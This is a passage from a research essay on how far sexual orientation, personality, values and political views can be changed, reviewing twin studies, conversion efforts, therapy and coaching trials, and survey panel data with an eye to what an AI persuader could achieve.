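Twin studies of attraction itself give varied results. Burri, Cherkas and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Female Sexual Orientation*, estimated a heritability of 25 per cent among 4,426 British women. *Causal Influences of Same-Sex Attraction on Psychological Distress and Risky Sexual Behaviors* reported correlations of 0.71 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. The formulas then give an h² of 0.92 and a c² of −0.21. Because c² is a share, it can't be negative, so at least one of the formulas'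 assumptions must fail here. Perhaps some genes work only in combinations that identical twins always share and fraternal twins seldom do. A heritability of around a third is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but it could easily be off by half.

### Influences before birth

If genes account for about a third of the differences in sexual orientation, the rest need not come from upbringing, and later experience may not be able to undo it. In a twin study, "environment" means everything except genes, including conditions in the womb. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, for example, thousands of women who took the drug thalidomide in early pregnancy had babies with severely shortened limbs. The cause was environmental, but the effect was permanent and persuasion could not have changed it. A trait can likewise be fixed early, perhaps before birth, without being very heritable.

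The best-known candidate for such an influence on sexual orientation is having older brothers. The more older brothers a man has, the more likely he is to be gay. *Birth Order and Family Size of UK Biobank Subjects* describes this as the one reliable finding from almost 90 years of research on the families of gay people. Researchers often say that each older brother raises the odds by about a third. Vilsmeier, Kossmeier and colleagues (2023) calculate in *The fraternal birth-order effect as a statistical artefact* that, if 2 per cent of men without older brothers are gay, the figure is 2.6 per cent for men with one. It is about 6 per cent for men with four, so most men with several older brothers are straight.

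The evidence suggests that this pattern arises in the womb rather than from growing up among boys. *Fecundity of Paternal and Maternal Non-Parental Female Relatives* cites research linking male homosexuality to biological older brothers, even those raised in another household, but not to stepbrothers or adoptive brothers. *Examining the Fraternal Birth Order Effect and Sexual Orientation* reports that, in a Czech and Slovak sample of 698 gay and 843 straight men, each older brother from the same mother was associated with 35 per cent higher odds of being gay. For other older brothers the figure was 7 per cent, which could be due to chance, but few of the men had such brothers, so this part of the test was weak.

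According to the leading explanation, a mother's immune system reacts to male proteins from her earlier sons, and her antibodies then affect how a later son's brain develops. Fořt (2026), in *Fraternal Birth Order Effect and Other Sibship Effects*, finds direct support in one laboratory study, in which mothers of gay men had more antibodies against one such protein than mothers of straight men. This evidence is thin, and Vilsmeier and colleagues call the idea speculation. They also argue that most researchers failed to separate the effect of older brothers from the effect of older siblings in general. After correcting for this, they found a small association that varied greatly between samples and did not seem specific to men. They do accept strong evidence from a Dutch register of nine million people that the effect exists in both sexes. A theory about male proteins does not easily explain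 an effect in women, though Fořt mentions attempts to extend the theory to them.

In twin studies, shared environment can also include effects that have nothing to do with parenting. Twins have the same older brothers, so if having older brothers makes both twins more likely to be gay, the formulas count that effect as shared environment.

Other evidence suggests that orientation starts to form early. Adults remember first feeling attracted to someone at about age 10, and gay adults typically felt same-sex attraction before having any same-sex experience. Many of these gay adults had behaved more like children of the other sex since long before that age, sometimes from the age of two. Bailey and colleagues report that when only one of two identical twins is gay, that twin usually recalls much more of such behaviour in childhood. Whatever made the twins differ must therefore have begun by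 then, and it wasn't their genes or, probably, a general feature of their home.

### Boys whom doctors and parents turned into girls

Between 1960 and 2000, many American doctors believed that a boy without a normal penis would be happier as a girl. Some of these boys had lost their penis in a surgical accident. Others were born with cloacal exstrophy, a severe malformation of the abdomen that also affects the genitals. Surgeons castrated them and gave them female-looking genitals, and their parents brought them up as girls. They had all had normal levels of male hormones before birth.

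Bailey and colleagues found seven published cases with information about the person's later sexual orientation. Five of these people were reassigned as female at birth, and the other two at 7 and 17 months. All seven were attracted only or mainly to women. Six had come to identify as male, and the seventh was still living as a woman.

A more thorough social intervention is hard to imagine. It started in infancy, lasted for years, and involved parents, doctors and surgeons. If upbringing determined which sex people find attractive, these seven should have been attracted to men. Bailey and colleagues conclude that male heterosexuality is at least partly established before birth, and they see no reason to think male homosexuality is any different. The second claim is an extrapolation, since all seven were attracted to women.

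Seven cases can't rule out a partial effect of upbringing. If upbringing had redirected the attraction of one boy in five, a group of seven would still have about a one in five chance of including no such boy. The parents also knew their child had been born male, which may have changed how they acted. And the cases overrepresent people who had rejected being female. Several others with cloacal exstrophy who still lived as women refused to discuss their attractions. *Updates on the Care of Cloacal Exstrophy* describes a group of 14 such children, 8 of whom had gone back to living as male. No comparable cases exist for girls.

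### Change that nobody planned

Even if orientation forms early, it might still shift during adult life. Psychologists describe a trait's stability in two ways. Rank-order stability is how far people keep their position relative to one another, expressed as a correlation between measurements at two times. Mean-level change is how far the group's average moves. Children's height, for example, shows high rank-order stability despite a large mean-level change. A class grows by nearly 30 centimetres on average between the ages of five and ten, but the tallest at five are mostly still among the tallest at ten.

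Long-term studies of sexual orientation seldom report either figure for attraction. Most ask people twice how they describe themselves and count how many answers changed. Mock and Eibach (2011), in *Stability and Change in Sexual Orientation Identity Over a 10-Year Period*, found that a little over 2 per cent of 2,560 American adults, aged 47 on average, had changed their answer after ten years. According to Lancaster University's *One in 15 in changed reported sexual identity over a six-year period*, 6.6 per cent of 22,673 people in Britain changed theirs between 2011–2013 and 2017–2019.

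*Gender, Heteronormative Attitudes, and Sexual Identity Stability and Change* (Campbell and Silva, 2025) uses a national survey of Australians that asks about sexual identity every four years. About 3 per cent of respondents changed their answer between 2012 and 2016, and 4 per cent between 2016 and 2020. In the later period, the share who changed varied widely between groups.

| Label in 2016 | People | Same label in 2020 | Straight in 2020 | Some other label in 2020 |
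|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10,052 | 97.8% | – | 2.2% |
| Gay or lesbian | 163 | 93.3% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Bisexual | 190 | 56.3% | 29.5% | 14.2% |
| Other | 71 | 31.0% | 46.5% | 22.5% |
| Unsure | 85 | 28.2% | 40.0% | 31.8% |

Only one of the 163 gay or lesbian respondents called themselves straight four years later, and only 3 of 139 had done so in the earlier period. Almost all the changes were into or out of the middle categories. Some people who switched to "straight" may not have changed at all, but misunderstood the question the first time. They were about 50 years old on average, and 19 per cent had a degree, whereas those who kept a non-straight label were about 41, and 39 per cent had a degree. However, older people may also have felt more pressure to call themselves straight.

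People can change how they label their sexual orientation in response to social life, even if their attractions stay the same. Bisexual and other non-straight women were more likely to switch to "straight" if they held conventional views about marriage and family. Men were more likely to make this switch if they opposed equal rights for gay couples. All seven people who called themselves straight and then moved in with a same-sex partner changed their label. Sexual behaviour also changes with circumstances. Bailey and colleagues mention people who have same-sex relationships in prisons, boarding schools or the military and return to relationships with the other sex when they leave.

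Diamond's *Female Bisexuality From Adolescence to Adulthood* is the best-known study to look at attraction as well as labels. It followed 79 young women who called themselves lesbian or bisexual or rejected labels. Over ten years, two thirds of them changed their label at least once, and a third did so twice or more. More of the women moved to "bisexual" or no label than to "lesbian". Their attractions changed much less. Bailey and colleagues put the typical change at about one point on the Kinsey scale, which runs from 0 (entirely heterosexual) to 6 (entirely homosexual).

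Diamond calls this sexual fluidity, meaning that some people can feel desire for either sex in certain situations, whatever their general orientation. It seems to be more common among women. In laboratory tests, men's physical arousal closely matches the sex they say they are attracted to, and women's matches much less closely. Women are also more likely than men to become attracted to someone of their own sex through a close friendship. Diamond has suggested that emotional attachment can lead to sexual desire, and that this link may be particularly strong in women.

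Surveys of the general population show a smaller difference between the sexes. In Australia, 4.6 per cent of women and 3.4 per cent of men changed their sexual orientation label between 2016 and 2020. Savin-Williams, Joyner and Rieger (2012), in *Prevalence and stability of self-reported sexual orientation identity during young adulthood*, found that among 12,287 young Americans, men's reported identity was more stable than women's over about six years. But *Stability and Change in Gender Identity and Sexual Orientation* notes that some studies of young people find no difference. Diamond's study can't show whether the sexes differ, because it included no men and no women who called themselves heterosexual at the start.

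None of this shows that anyone can steer attraction. The women in Diamond's study ended up with various patterns of attraction, usually close to the ones they had started with, and nobody had chosen those outcomes for them. A persuader would need to move a particular person towards an outcome chosen beforehand. Among the Mormons whom Lefevor and colleagues followed, people who were trying to reduce their same-sex attraction reduced it no more than people who were not trying.

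People can also mistake unplanned change for the effect of an intervention. In Australia, about three in ten people who called themselves bisexual in 2016 called themselves straight four years later. A programme that enrolled only people who called themselves bisexual and had no effect on them could have reported a success rate of about 30 per cent, and its clients might well have believed that it worked.

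### Why heritability does not measure resistance to change

Phenylketonuria is a disorder that people inherit through a single gene. Their bodies can't properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein, and without treatment it builds up and severely damages the brain. Doctors now test newborn babies for the disorder and put those who have it on a special diet. Most of them develop normal intelligence, even though they still have the faulty gene.

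A native accent is the opposite case. A baby born to Glaswegian parents and adopted in Texas will grow up sounding Texan, so the accent is not genetic. Yet someone who moves from Glasgow to Texas at 40 may keep their accent for life, even if they have good reasons to lose it and work with a voice coach.

Heritability also depends on the population and the period. If no child with phenylketonuria got the diet, the gene would account for nearly all the difference in intelligence between those with the disorder and everyone else. If every such child got it, the gene would matter far less, even though the biology would be the same. A heritability estimate reflects the conditions when researchers collected the data, and a new kind of treatment or persuader could change those conditions.

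Heritability and rank-order stability have another limitation that matters particularly for AI. Both measure differences between people, so neither registers a change that affects everyone equally. Average height rose by several centimetres in many countries during the twentieth century, mostly because of better food and health, yet height remained highly heritable. If an AI moved everyone's view of some policy by 20 points in the same direction, twins would resemble each other as much as before, and everyone would keep their rank.

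A small estimate for the shared environment, c², means only that the ordinary differences between homes in the population studied, such as how strict or religious the parents are, make little difference to the trait. Twin studies often find a small c², and for Swedish men it was zero. People who say that parents have little influence usually rely on such estimates, but twin studies can't measure the effect of something that hardly any parent does. If every family in a study speaks Swedish, differences between homes can't explain anything about the children's native language, though any of these families could have raised a Japanese speaker by moving to Japan. The Swedish estimate also can't show what a superhuman persuader could do, because no parent in the registry had those abilities.

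For sexual orientation, the twin data don't establish that c², the share of variation due to the environment twins share, is small. The Swedish confidence interval for men reaches 0.46, and the pooled estimate by Bailey and colleagues is 0.25. The better evidence against an influence of parenting comes from the boys whose parents raised them as girls.

### Which evidence matters most

The most relevant evidence on whether a persuader could change a trait comes from deliberate attempts to change it. Change efforts and the cases of the reassigned boys are both evidence of this kind. This evidence covers only the methods people have tried, and it is only as reliable as the measurements of their results.

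If a trait stays stable over ten years of adulthood, that is some evidence that it is hard to change, because an adult meets many influences in that time, including friends, lovers, books and advertisements. But the evidence is weak if none of those influences was aimed at the trait. For example, someone who can't swim at 20 may still be unable to at 50 and then learn in a month of lessons.

Heritability can suggest where to look for causes, but it can't show how a trait would respond to an influence that was rare or absent when researchers collected the data. If it did measure resistance to change, a heritability of about a third would make sexual orientation look fairly easy to alter. Better evidence that orientation is hard to alter, at least in men, is that few gay men come to call themselves straight and that deliberate attempts to redirect attraction have a poor record.

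## Personality: stable, heritable and partly changeable

The best estimates put the heritability of personality traits slightly above that of sexual orientation, yet personality changes measurably within weeks when people see a therapist. So the failure of conversion therapy doesn't show that deep traits in general resist persuasion. But the changes in personality are modest, and in nearly all the studies the participants were at least willing to change.

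### Five traits and how psychologists measure them

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Extraversion is how sociable, assertive and energetic someone is. Agreeableness is how compassionate and trusting they are, and conscientiousness is how organised and responsible they are. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and volatile emotions, and its opposite is emotional stability. Openness to experience covers imagination, curiosity and appreciation of art. Everyone has each trait to some degree, and most people are near the middle.

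Most researchers measure the traits by asking people about themselves. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) used a common questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "I am someone who is relaxed and handles stress well" from 1 to 5. Twelve statements make up the score for each trait.

A trait score is a person's description of themselves, so someone who has just spent eight weeks learning to be calmer may not judge accurately whether it worked.

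### Genes and stability

Vukasović and Bratko's (2015) meta-analysis, *Heritability of personality*, combined 62 independent results and estimated heritability at 40 per cent. Estimates were similar for men and women but differed by study design. Twin studies gave 47 per cent, while family and adoption studies gave 22 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the assumptions behind twin studies can make their estimates too high.

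Geneticists have since looked for the genes involved. The largest search so far, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), combined data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait, and found 1,260 genetic variants associated with personality. All the common variants together accounted for only 4.8 to 9.3 per cent of the differences in each trait, or up to about 13 per cent with questionnaires of typical reliability. The associations largely held up within families, so differences between homes are unlikely to explain them. They were also much the same whether people rated themselves or were rated by someone close to them, which suggests that the questionnaires measure more than people's flattering views of themselves.

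Adults also tend to keep their place relative to others. Roberts (2000) pooled 152 studies that had measured the same people more than once. The correlation between measurements taken 6.7 years apart was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) drew on hundreds of newer studies and found that stability rises steeply in early life but hardly at all after about 25, and that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones.

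Personality is less stable over longer intervals. Among the students in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation was about 0.68 over three years and 0.56 over six. The students also became considerably more agreeable as a group, by 0.72 of a standard deviation over the six years. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people differ, and about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

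Average trait levels also change over a lifetime. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, followed the Big Five in 166,971 people from Germany, Australia, the Netherlands and the United States. The traits changed with age about as much as income, self-esteem and life satisfaction did, and often more. In a survey, 887 Americans guessed that the Big Five were among the things that change least. Wright and colleagues suspect that some people assume heritable traits cannot change.

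Almost none of this change was planned. *Life events and personality change*, a meta-analysis covering 121,187 people, found that particular life events had reliable but fairly small effects on personality. Graduation, a first job, marriage and divorce were among those with the strongest effects.

### What therapy does

Therapists aim for a particular change, even if few of them think of it as changing someone's personality. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) covers 207 studies that measured traits before and after an intervention, usually psychotherapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion.

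A change of 0.4 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th to about the 66th percentile. Turning a clear introvert, at the 16th percentile, into an equally clear extravert, at the 84th, would take a change five times as large. Roberts told the University of Illinois News Bureau, "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert" (*Counseling, antidepressants change personality (for the better), team reports*).

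The change was still large by the standards of the field. People usually become more emotionally stable as they age, and about three months of treatment produced roughly half the increase seen over the whole of adult life. Roberts has described the speed of the change as the biggest surprise. Most of it came in the first month, and it levelled off after three. Patients with anxiety disorders changed most and those with substance use problems least. The kind of therapy made little difference, though the average study had only 91 participants, too few to detect a small advantage for one method over another.

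Therapy can change average trait levels while leaving people in nearly the same order relative to one another. Hengartner, von Wyl and colleagues (*Personality Traits and Psychopathology Over the Course of Six Months*, 2020) followed 47 patients in Zurich and found that their rank order stayed nearly the same on all five traits. Average neuroticism, extraversion and openness changed modestly, while agreeableness and conscientiousness hardly changed.

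### Changing on purpose

Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) report in *You Have to Follow Through* that 85 to 95 per cent of people, depending on the trait, want to change in the socially desirable direction. Wanting to change helps somewhat, but acting on it matters more. In two 16-week experiments in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), people who wanted to increase a trait tended to report an increase. Asking them to come up with their own general plans added nothing, but having them make concrete plans helped. Hudson and colleagues later offered people weekly challenges, such as talking to a stranger. Completing the challenges predicted change, but just accepting them did not.

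The largest test of deliberate change, published in 2021, was a randomised trial of a smartphone coaching app with 1,523 participants, who each chose a trait to work on. The programme lasted three months, and a chatbot in the app contacted participants twice a day, according to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*. App users changed more than the control group in the directions they had chosen, and still reported the changes three months after the programme ended.

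*A systematic review of volitional personality change research* (Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn, 2024) found a more modest average change of 0.22 standard deviations from before to after, based on 26 estimates from programmes of this kind. The uncertainty range runs from almost zero to 0.43.

*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a much larger effect from a much smaller trial. Its results cover 44 of the original 60 participants, some with multiple sclerosis and some healthy older adults, who stayed to the end of a 12-week programme or its waiting list. Those in the programme set goals, tracked them on their phones and talked to a coach. Their conscientiousness rose by 0.93 standard deviations, while that of the people on the waiting list did not change. With so few participants and so many dropouts, the true effect could easily be much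 smaller.

The 2021 app came out before today's language models, which can hold an open-ended conversation. In a newer randomised experiment with 400 people, a language model taught intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. It explained the idea, asked participants how it applied to their own lives and had them invent situations where they would need it. Improvements larger than measurement error would explain were three times as common among these participants as among people who spent the same time on something else. The gains had not faded two weeks later. However, intellectual humility isn't one of the Big Five, and participants may have given answers they knew would look good after a long conversation about its value.

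### How far to trust the results

People around the app's users noticed smaller changes than the users reported. Some of the reported change may therefore have been wishful thinking, though a friend sees only part of someone's life and could easily miss a drop in private worry. Few other trials have asked anyone except the participants. Jarrett (2017), in *A little discussed effect of therapy*, notes that the therapy studies relied almost entirely on patients' ratings of themselves. He adds that only some traits improved, whereas all of them might have if patients had simply come to think better of themselves.

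Küchler and colleagues tried a different check, adding a reaction-time test to the questionnaire. They gave 165 adults eight weekly two-hour sessions, first on handling stress and emotions and then on social skills. In the reaction-time test, participants sorted words as fast as they could. Someone who is quicker when "calm" is paired with "me" than with "others" has a stronger automatic association between themselves and calmness. The table gives the average scores, with higher numbers meaning calmer or more extraverted.

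| Measure | Age group | Before | After 8 weeks | 3 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, questionnaire | Younger | 2.86 | 3.22 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| | Older | 2.85 | 3.28 | 3.36 | 3.35 |
| Emotional stability, reaction time | Younger | 0.31 | 0.26 | – | 0.25 |
| | Older | 0.36 | 0.29 | – | 0.45 |
| Extraversion, questionnaire | Younger | 3.21 | 3.44 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
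| | Older | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
| Extraversion, reaction time | Younger | −0.22 | −0.04 | – | −0.02 |
| | Older | −0.20 | −0.10 | – | −0.02 |

Emotional stability rose by about 0.65 standard deviations on the questionnaire and stayed up for a year, but it did not rise on the reaction-time test during the training. For extraversion, more than half of the questionnaire gain had gone after a year, while the reaction-time gain remained. It is unclear why the measures differed. People may have learned to see themselves as calm before they became automatically calm, or the reaction-time test may be a poor measure of emotional stability. Only 100 of the 165 participants took part in the last round, and these averages have no comparison group, although the team used a waiting list for comparison in a separate analysis. Participants over 50 changed as much as younger ones.

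Therapy research needs comparison groups because people tend to look for a therapist when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better some months later anyway. In the trials that Roberts and colleagues collected, treated patients changed more than untreated ones, a difference that natural recovery can't explain. But people on a waiting list know that their treatment hasn't started, so they have little reason to expect a change or to report one. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues (2026), in *Volitional Personality Development*, therefore want more trials in which the control group also gets some plausible activity, along with ratings by others and longer follow-up.

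It is also unclear whether therapy changes personality or just relieves depression and anxiety. A depressed person will agree that they are "someone who worries a lot", and may disagree once the depression has passed. Tracking mood and traits together could show whether one accounts for the other, but Roberts found too few studies that had done this, so the team relied on less direct evidence. Traits also changed in studies of people who weren't ill, and in the roughly 50 studies with a later follow-up, the changes lasted well over a year without fading. Roberts tentatively concludes that the traits themselves had changed.

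Two of the newer trials support this. Küchler and colleagues excluded anyone with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, so their participants had little illness to recover from. In the conscientiousness trial, participants became more conscientious, but their depression and anxiety did not change.

Even when a trait really changes, the person may be returning to how they were before. In *Personality Change following Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Severe Health Anxiety*, patients with an extreme fear of illness began up to one standard deviation above the population average on traits related to neuroticism. Treatment moved them towards the average on those traits but did not significantly change their extraversion or aggression, which were already fairly typical. Evidence that therapy can make unusually anxious people more like everyone else is only weak evidence that anyone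 could talk a calm person into lasting anxiety or make a cautious person reckless.

### When the person has not chosen the change

Nearly everyone in these trials was a volunteer, and many were keen. Participants in the eight-week training paid a fee of up to 80 euros, which they could earn back. Most of the eligible people who had expressed interest never enrolled.

Hudson has tested whether people can change a trait they didn't choose to work on. As Neuroscience News reports in *Which Personality Traits Can Be Improved Without Personal Motivation?*, participants did tasks over four weeks to become either more conscientious or more emotionally stable. The conscientiousness tasks worked whether or not people had chosen that trait, but the emotional stability tasks worked only for people who had chosen to work on it. This may be because conscientiousness depends more on what people do. Someone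 who lays out their clothes the night before will be better organised the next morning, however they feel about it, while a calming exercise may not work on someone who makes no real effort to calm down.

These participants hadn't chosen the trait, but they had agreed to do the tasks, and hardly anyone objects to becoming calmer or tidier. No trial here tried to give people a trait they were determined not to have, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow one. The trials therefore tested people who were willing or indifferent, and we can learn little from them about people who resist.

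People may also change without noticing any attempt to change them. In a randomised experiment at the National University of Singapore, people discussed personal topics with a chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Afterwards they described their own personalities as more like the chatbot's, though nobody had asked for this change. Longer conversations were associated with a closer match. This was a change in how people saw themselves shortly after a chat, and it may not have affected their behaviour the following week.

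Conversion therapy shows that people can fail to change even when they desperately want to, and the results for conscientiousness suggest that some traits can change without any wish to change them. Traits like emotional stability fall in between, and whether they change seems to depend on whether the person wants them to. For those traits, a persuader might start by getting the person to want the change. Whether it would be good to become more trusting, for example, is a question of belief and attitude, and someone persuaded that it would be might then do the exercises willingly. This would be slow, and the person could stop at any point. The changes would also be modest, as they are even for eager volunteers.

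### Drugs and brain injury

*The process and mechanisms of personality change*, a 2024 review, concludes that personality usually changes gradually and modestly. According to the review, change can be abrupt and far-reaching when people attempt it deliberately or when the cause is biological. Biological causes do produce far-reaching change, but trials of deliberate change have shown little of it.

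Antidepressants are the mildest case. Roberts and colleagues included drug treatment in their review, and Roberts singles out a trial by Tang and colleagues (2009). Patients on the antidepressant paroxetine reported a much larger fall in neuroticism than patients on a placebo whose depression had improved equally, so the drug seems to have lowered neuroticism more than relief from depression would explain. Patients whose neuroticism had fallen were also less likely to relapse into depression. Talking treatments lower neuroticism too, so drugs and conversation have some of the same effects.

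Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward, and some drugs for the disease work by mimicking dopamine. A minority of patients who take these drugs begin to gamble compulsively, spend recklessly or think constantly about sex, sometimes after a lifetime of moderation. This happens without anyone persuading them and without their wanting to change. The urges often subside when a doctor lowers the dose.

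Damage to the front of the brain can have even more drastic effects. A considerate person may become tactless and impulsive, or lose interest in nearly everything, and relatives sometimes feel that they are living with a stranger. The change can be immediate and may be permanent. Neither therapists nor coaching apps have produced a comparable change, with or without the person's consent.

These physical causes are also imprecise. A neurologist can't decide which patient will start to gamble, and a head injury won't make someone trust a particular adviser more.

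## Basic values and political outlook

Basic values and political outlook are about as heritable as personality, and most adults rarely change them permanently. Deliberate attempts to change them have usually had little or no effect. Yet societies have changed their views on race, sex and marriage within a lifetime, partly because people changed their minds and partly because younger generations grew up with different views.

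### What a basic value is

Many researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. His *Understanding values* describes values as beliefs tied to feelings and to desirable goals that motivate action. They are beliefs only in a loose sense. Someone who values security wants to be safe and feels uneasy when safety is at risk, across many situations, so the value works as a disposition.

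Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Achievement and power (self-enhancement) lie opposite benevolence and universalism (self-transcendence). Universalism means concern for all people and for nature. The tenth value, hedonism, sits between stimulation and achievement. Neighbouring values are compatible, while opposite ones tend to conflict, so a person who values tradition highly will usually value novelty less. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) presented the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide more or less finely, like a colour wheel.

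Most surveys try to measure values by asking about attitudes to religion, politics or work, an approach the European Social Survey (2023) criticises as piecemeal. Its own questionnaire describes a series of people, such as someone who thinks it important to be rich, and asks respondents how much each person is like them. Nearly everyone rates most values as fairly important, so researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating from their rating of each value to see its relative importance to that respondent.

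People with the same value can hold opposite attitudes. Two women may both care most about security, yet one opposes a gun law because she thinks a gun protects her family, while the other supports it because she thinks guns put her family at risk. Someone who persuaded the first woman that guns at home mostly injure the people who live there could change her attitude to the law, and her concern for security would make that change more likely.

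### Genes and upbringing

Twin studies of values give results similar to those for personality. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from about 25 to 86 per cent, but this range overstates how heritable values are because it excludes the non-significant estimates, which will mostly be low. Shared family environment generally had weaker effects. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2015), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, likewise attribute the resemblance between parents and children mainly to their shared genes.

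Research on political outlook often uses a conservatism questionnaire, which measures a bundle of attitudes by having people answer yes, no or "?" to short phrases such as "death penalty" and "school prayer". Hatemi and colleagues pooled results from several such questionnaires in 2014. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015), genes accounted on average for 40 per cent of the variation in those results, the shared environment for 18 per cent and everything else for 42 per cent. Hatemi and colleagues also searched the genome for variants linked to conservatism and found none that passed the usual statistical threshold.

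These averages may understate the role of genes, because people tend to choose partners who share their politics. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. If such partners are also genetically similar in ways that influence politics, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. The standard formulas then count some of the twins' genetic resemblance as an effect of their home environment.

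Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German twin families, including parents and other siblings. They measured authoritarianism (a preference for order, obedience and convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). Both were partly heritable. Parents also had a non-genetic influence on their children's authoritarianism. A further 17 per cent of the differences in authoritarianism came from genes and home environment acting in the same direction, as when authoritarian parents pass on their genes and also run a strict household. Parents had no detectable non-genetic influence on social dominance orientation. The questionnaires had only four items each, so the finer distinctions are uncertain.

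Religion shows most clearly what parents can and can't pass on. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* reports a study of 273 pairs of male twins, aged 33 on average, who described how religious they were at the time and how religious they remembered being in adolescence.

| What researchers measured | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism, pooled studies | 40% | 18% | 42% |
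| Authoritarianism, earlier twin studies | 30–50% | 10–30% | the rest |
| Social dominance, earlier twin studies | about 30% | about 10% | about 60% |
| Religiousness in adolescence, as remembered | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Religiousness of the same men as adults | 44% | 18% | 38% |

Men's memories of their adolescence may be biased by how religious they are now, but other research supports the same conclusion. According to the University of Bremen, a meta-analysis of twin and family studies since 1999 found that genetic differences in religiousness emerge as people develop, and that life partners and other people outside the family have a growing influence. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* is a partial exception, because it found that the shared environment had a large influence on most measures among 2,237 Danish twins, most of them already in their twenties or thirties.

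Religious affiliation follows upbringing more closely than religiousness does. A child becomes a Lutheran or a Hindu because the people around her are, and no plausible gene would make her a Lutheran if they were all Hindu. How often she prays when nobody expects her to, and how much her religion matters to her, depend more on temperament. Kulveit's example of Christian parents whose five-year-old believes in God therefore holds for a child of that age. By 33, she may still call herself a Christian, but her parents will probably have much less influence on how devout she is.

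### Whether adults change their minds for good

People often give different answers when asked the same survey question twice. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested two explanations. In the active updating model, people change their minds and then answer from their new position. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency, formed earlier in life, and drifts from it only briefly.

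They used the General Social Survey, an American survey that questioned the same people three times over four years. If people update for good, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people have settled views, the first and second answers are equally good clues to the underlying tendency. The test fits this equation to each question:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

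Here α is a constant, β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second. Settled views give a φ of 0.5, and pure updating brings it close to 1.

One question Kiley and Vaisey examined was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all 257 had settled views, the answer that departed from their view was as likely to be the first as the second, so about half should have returned to their first answer by the third round. About 129 would then have kept their new answer, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That estimate is probably too low, since some people who had really changed would be among the expected 129. If everyone who really changed kept the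 new answer and half of the others went back, about 37 people really changed, still under 2 per cent.

Across 183 questions and scales, φ mostly fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Seventy-five of them, including many about abortion, race and gender, showed no evidence of updating. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, no more than 5 per cent of people changed lastingly on any question, and even if that figure were doubled, lasting change would still be uncommon. Some views were still forming in early adulthood. For example, people under 30 sometimes moved permanently between liberal and conservative, but there was no sign of this among older people.

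Changes in public behaviour lasted better than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see her the next week. Switching party was also more likely to last than moving along the liberal-conservative scale.

The test cannot distinguish random errors in people's answers from temporary changes of mind, so these errors push φ towards 0.5. A shift that moves everybody equally changes the constant α but not φ, so the test misses it, as heritability estimates do. Four years is also a short time in which to observe people changing.

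Lersch answered the last objection in 2023 with surveys from five countries, some following people for up to 36 years. A model in which each person drifts steadily in their own direction fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, while the settled model fitted best for 112 and the updating model for none. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out that the two sides hardly disagree about the facts, because the drift Lersch found averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, and measure how much of the lasting difference between people came from change during the survey, using 609 questions from seven surveys. Change was common but generally small, and smaller among American college graduates than among people without a degree.

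By comparison, therapy patients' personality traits changed by about five times Lersch's figure in 24 weeks, so years of stability don't show that adults would resist a determined effort to change them.

### What deliberate attempts achieve

The psychologist Milton Rokeach had students rank 18 values, then showed them that students typically put freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested this meant they cared more about their own freedom than other people's. More than a year later, these students still ranked equality higher than a control group did, and more of them had responded to an invitation to join a civil rights organisation. In 2014, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv reported that a half-hour exercise made students rate benevolence as more important, and that the effect lasted at least four weeks. Both experiments encouraged something the students already thought good, so they don't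 show that anyone could talk a generous person into valuing power.

Election campaigns usually aim to change votes, which is simpler than changing values, but they have little success. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people when they contacted them long before election day, but those effects faded. Most voters know which party they support by the time a canvasser visits, and a leaflet adds little to what they know.

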